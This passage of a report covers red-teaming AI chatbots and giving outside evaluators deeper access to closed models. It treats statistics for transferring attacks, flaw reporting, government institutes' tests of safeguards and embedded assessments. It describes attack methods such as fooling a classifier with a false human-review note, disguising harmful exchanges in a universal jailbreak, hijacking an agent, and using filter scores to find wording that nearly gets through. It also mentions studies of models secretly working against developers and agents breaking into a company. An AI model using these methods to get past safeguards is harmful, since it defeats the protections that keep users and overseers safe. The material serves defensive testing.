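The scope must also list what the team may not attempt. Longpre and colleagues warn that deliberately getting a model to produce certain content can be illegal even in a red-team exercise, particularly with systems that generate images or video. The team needs legal advice before it designs any test concerning child sexual abuse material.

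The held-out set shows whether a method works beyond the cases used to develop it. If a team revises its attacks until they succeed on 80 of 100 development cases, some of that success will come from details of those cases. If the same methods succeed on only 50 of 100 new cases, 50% is the better estimate of their success rate on the local model. The two sets should contain different scenarios, because putting one wording of a request in the development set and another in the held-out set will inflate the held-out result.

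The team also has to keep its methods fixed once it has seen the held-out results. If it improves them after that, the held-out cases become development cases, and the team needs a new held-out set.

The staging copy lets the team find broken inputs and try attacks that would be too risky with real customers' data. For example, the team can test an attack on the chatbot's email tool by trying to make it send a harmless message to an address the team controls. If the chatbot uses a closed model, the staging copy sends requests to the provider, so the provider's terms also apply to these tests. The firm's monitoring may be off or have different alert settings on the staging copy, in which case an attack that goes undetected there reveals little about detection on the live system.

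When the team tests the live chatbot, someone at the firm and someone at the provider should know which account it is using and when, so that they can tell the test from a real attack on the same day. If the firm wants to measure how the staff who watch the alerts react, it needn't tell them about the test, as long as someone with authority can step in. If the team reaches a real person's data, it should stop immediately, report the problem and delete its copies.

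### What 200 local successes predict

Suppose the team tries its methods on 400 held-out cases and produces 200 inputs that succeed on the local model. It sends each one to the live chatbot once. Transfer rates between different models vary enormously, but for a well-defended product the team might plan for 5% or 1%. These are the results to expect if the inputs succeed or fail independently:

| Inputs sent live | Expected successes at 5% | Chance of none at 5% | Expected successes at 1% | Chance of none at 1% |
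|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 200 | 10 | under 0.01% | 2 | 13% |

At a 5% transfer rate, the team should expect 10 successes from 200 inputs, and will usually see between 4 and 16. At 1%, it should expect 2, but has a 13% chance of seeing none (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). With only 20 inputs, it would probably see none at 1%, and could easily see none at 5%. The firm should know this before it agrees to a very small live test.

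If all 200 inputs fail, the 95% upper bound on the transfer rate is about 1.5%. If the inputs are only 20 different tricks, each worded ten ways, the bound could be as high as about 14%.

Judging errors matter more when real successes are rare. At a 1% transfer rate, about 198 of the 200 inputs fail. If an automated judge wrongly marks 2% of the failures as successes, it adds about four false successes to the two real ones. A person should therefore read every answer that the judge marks as a success.

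The 5% is also a share of only the 200 inputs that worked on the local model. If 10 of them work on the chatbot, the transfer rate is 5%, but the team has broken the chatbot on 2.5% of the 400 held-out cases. The 2.5% may be too low, because the team never sent the chatbot the 200 inputs that failed on the local model. Some of these could work, just as 9 of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5 in Korgul and colleagues' tests had failed on DeepSeek-R1.

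To allow for this, the team can also send a random 50 of the 200 inputs that failed locally. If one works, the best estimate is that about four of the 200 would, which raises the total to 14 of 400, or 3.5%. A single success is weak evidence for that figure, but it shows that local testing screened out at least one working attack. The team should also send 50 of the harmful requests with no attack added, because the chatbot may answer some of them anyway.

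These inputs use 300 of the 600 live calls. The team can use the other 300 to repeat each of the 10 successful inputs 30 times, which shows whether an attack works nearly every time or succeeded by chance. This plan doesn't retry the inputs that failed, so a cautious team might repeat some of them as well.

### Reporting the flaws

An attack that transfers exposes a flaw in at least two AI systems, so the tester may need to tell several developers. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that companies rarely pass reports on to others who may be affected, so the tester must submit each one separately. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 reporting systems accept anonymous reports, and nine allow public disclosure.

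The rules on what testers can report also differ. Google's programme defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three, and complaints about harmful content go through other channels. A team can save time by finding the right channel while writing the scope, before it has an urgent flaw to report.

Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the tester's location and how the tester accessed the model, such as through a website, an API or another company's product. Of these details, most forms collect only the model's name. *FLARE-AI* offers an open-source form that collects the rest and can send one report to several developers and incident databases. The survey gives good reasons to use a shared form, but it doesn't show that developers will fix flaws faster with one.

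The usual 90 days of confidentiality give the owner of a live product time to fix a flaw before the details are published. They help less with an open-weight model, because its developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. If the same input works on both, publishing it after the product is fixed would still expose everyone running the old weights. The team can instead publish the kind of weakness, the success rates and the number of local and live calls, and give the working input only to the developers.

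## How outside testers get deeper access to closed models

Testing a surrogate is a poor way to estimate how often a closed product fails, so a red team may do better to ask the developer for more access than customers get. Developers can provide this without sharing the model's weights.

The simplest way to give outside testers deeper access is to let them query a different version of the system, such as a helpful-only version or one with the filters switched off. In the *BioDisclose* tests, nobody could tell how GPT-5.6-Sol would have answered the requests its filter blocked. The testers could have found out if OpenAI had let them resend those requests with the filter off.

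Developers can also share filter scores with testers. Suppose a filter blocks every request that scores above 0.5, and two versions of an attack score 0.98 and 0.55. A customer would see two identical refusals, but a tester with the scores would know that the second version almost got through and could tell the developer which change in wording lowered the score.

A research interface lets outside testers run white-box tools on the developer's own servers. To steer a model, for example, a tester could submit contrasting texts and test scenarios, and the server would return only the steered model's answers. The developer could log every operation. Charnock and colleagues think tools for this kind of private access probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large computations.

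Sometimes the developer runs the white-box test itself and asks outsiders to check the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI sent them its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to some of their comments and published its reasons for rejecting others. Reviewers who see only the methods and results can find mistakes in a test but can't see what a different test would have found.

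Outside testers get the deepest access by working at the company, on its computers and among its staff. A firm that is only testing its own chatbot is unlikely to get that from its model provider. It could still ask for a record of which requests the provider's filter blocked, which reveals much less about the filter than the filter's scores do.

### What the US and UK institutes found in 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described the access they had given the US and UK government institutes, CAISI and AISI, and what the institutes had found.

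According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, helped CAISI understand how the system worked. CAISI then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. An attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

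At first, CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. CAISI then bypassed those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Testing a local copy of an open model could not have revealed the problem, because the attack depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's own software.

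AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models, unreleased versions of the safeguards, internal policy guidance, and the chains of thought of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections and stopped its enforcement system from banning AISI's accounts.

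AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described ways to get malicious content into or out of the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration to stop this. Towards the end of the testing, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, and set off many moderation flags while doing so. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker before they found such a jailbreak. AISI could complete the attack only because OpenAI had switched off the bans.

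Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on Constitutional Classifiers, the company's filters against jailbreaks. Anthropic gave both organizations a range of systems, from unprotected models to models with every safeguard. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and adapt it to each added protection. Anthropic calls the unprotected models "base models", which seems to mean models without safeguards rather than pretrained checkpoints. The testers also had the classifiers' scores, a list of known vulnerabilities and detailed rules on what the filters should block.

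The institutes found that they could fool an early classifier with a false note that a person had already reviewed the material. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, and Anthropic responded by redesigning its safeguards to resist other attacks of the same kind.

Both companies credit the access with much of this success. Anthropic writes that its documents spared the testers from "searching blindly", and AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that non-public tools and safeguard details helped. But nobody compared the institutes with an equally skilled team with only an ordinary account. The institutes also had months to work and frequent meetings with the companies' engineers, which may explain some of their findings.

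Neither company lists gradients or activations among what it provided. The testers learned a lot about the safeguards and could switch some of them off, but they seem to have treated the models as black boxes. The results are therefore better evidence for sharing filter scores, documents and unprotected versions than for sharing a model's internals.

### From testing models to working inside companies

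Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because a model can do harm inside the company long before customers get it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model, and the model may recognise the test. Apollo's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The problem arose well before there was a finished model to test. The example is a good one, though Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this kind of work.

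*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and non-public information comparable to that of employees who do similar work. The evaluators can work on site or remotely. GovAI recommends that the assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

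Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside testers deeper access in September 2026. Anthropic began in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Sizov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture.

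Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, according to IT Home's *Anthropic Opens Employee-Like Access to Outside AI Monitors* (2026, in Chinese). Critics still see possible conflicts of interest. They point to problems in the auditing industry and want stronger government regulation.

The public may see little of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

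METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. That matters because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier METR exercise, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that each company provided its most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies then approved which non-public details METR could disclose. Charnock and colleagues would still call this black-box access, although METR had far more information than a customer would.

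### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four assessors. The details below come from that announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it is assessing | What it may inspect |
|---|---|---|
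| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, including unreleased ones; relevant training data; test results; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | How training runs are going and how to correct them | Models' internals, using Goodfire's own software |
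| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Samples of checkpoints and transcripts from that run, and its monitoring records |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, and many transcripts |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

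The first embedded assessments concentrate on training and internal use. None of them tests whether customers can jailbreak an OpenAI product, although OpenAI wants outsiders to test that too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a September document in which the company asked for tests of its safeguards with "grey box access".

The assessors have more freedom to publish than OpenAI's outside testers had a year earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI reviewed and approved the testers' publications, and its contracts treated results from unreleased models as confidential. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

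A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because the main argument for embedding evaluators is that harm can begin before a model's release. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's management but still part of the organisation being assessed.

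Critics say the programme falls well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects to the narrow scopes. She says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to staff matters because it reveals problems the evaluators wouldn't have known to look for.

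The assessors disclose these limits. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" and treats the right to explain their limits publicly as essential to the agreement. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Seven weeks earlier, Apollo had argued that meaningful testing requires the same access an employee has.

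Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on embedded assessments, says that assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

These are reasonable grounds for starting with a pilot, but they don't explain why OpenAI gave less access than it had promised. Anthropic also had no standards to follow when it gave METR broader access a month earlier. If OpenAI has to approve each request for more access, an assessor can check the claims OpenAI presents but may miss a problem elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to be able to rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest of their four assurance levels, and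 they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

### Access and time under the European code

The European Union's code of practice, which applies to companies that sign it, is more specific about time than about access. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, who note that evaluators have often had much less, including one week with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025.

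Appropriate access may be best practice, the state of the art, or a more innovative process. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to their three access levels:

- **Best practice (AL1):** black-box access, which might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- **State of the art (AL2):** grey-box access, for a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
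- **More innovative processes (AL3):** white-box access, for a step change in capabilities or when the decision to release the model depends on the results.

On this interpretation, a company could sometimes satisfy the code with little more than an early account and some documents. A regulator could easily check whether evaluators had 20 days, but showing that their access was inappropriate would be much harder.

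A developer may keep changing a model during the required 20 days of testing, so the evaluators may test a different version from the one customers get. They can reduce this risk by repeating their most important tests on the final version.

### Theft, leaks and staff time

Developers object to deeper access mainly because someone could steal the weights, details of the safeguards could leak, and supporting outside testers takes up employees' time.

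Weight theft is the easiest risk to prevent, because testers don't need a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model, but a developer can limit how much data leaves its servers. If an interface returned at most one gigabyte a day, copying a model as large as Kimi K3, whose weights take up 2,800 gigabytes, would take more than seven years.

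A limit like this would restrict some research. If a layer produced 10,000 activations per token at two bytes each, a gigabyte would hold that layer's activations for only 50,000 tokens. Many tests need far less data, because a probe can run on the server and return one number per answer. The limit wouldn't protect small secrets, such as the number of activations in each layer, which testers may be able to infer from a few results.

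Leaked safeguard details are a harder problem, because a tester who has learned how a filter fails can't unlearn it. An evaluator who works with several companies might also accidentally carry one company's methods to another. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which files, and giving people only the information their role requires. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to only some of the audit team, on site.

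Attackers also target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but the incidents are still a good reason to keep secret material on the developer's own machines. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this by providing devices for embedded evaluators. GovAI similarly argues for embedding because it lets evaluators see more while the company keeps stronger security controls.

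Outside testing takes up company employees' time. In 2025, OpenAI's engineers met AISI about once a week and built special configurations for its tests, and Anthropic was in daily contact with the institutes during critical phases. Charnock and colleagues recommend shared standards, so that each evaluation doesn't begin with a long negotiation, and a liaison at the company to coordinate the work. A liaison saves time only if evaluators can also approach other employees directly. If they can't, the liaison gives the company another way to control what they learn.

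With these remedies, there is a strong case for letting vetted evaluators see more, but it is still unclear how much they can publish. A company has good reason to withhold the details of a working jailbreak until it has fixed the flaw. Redactions meant to stop competitors from catching up are harder to judge, because the public may need the same evidence to assess the risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Giving it to regulators would be the better safeguard, since someone outside the company could then check whether the redactions were justified.
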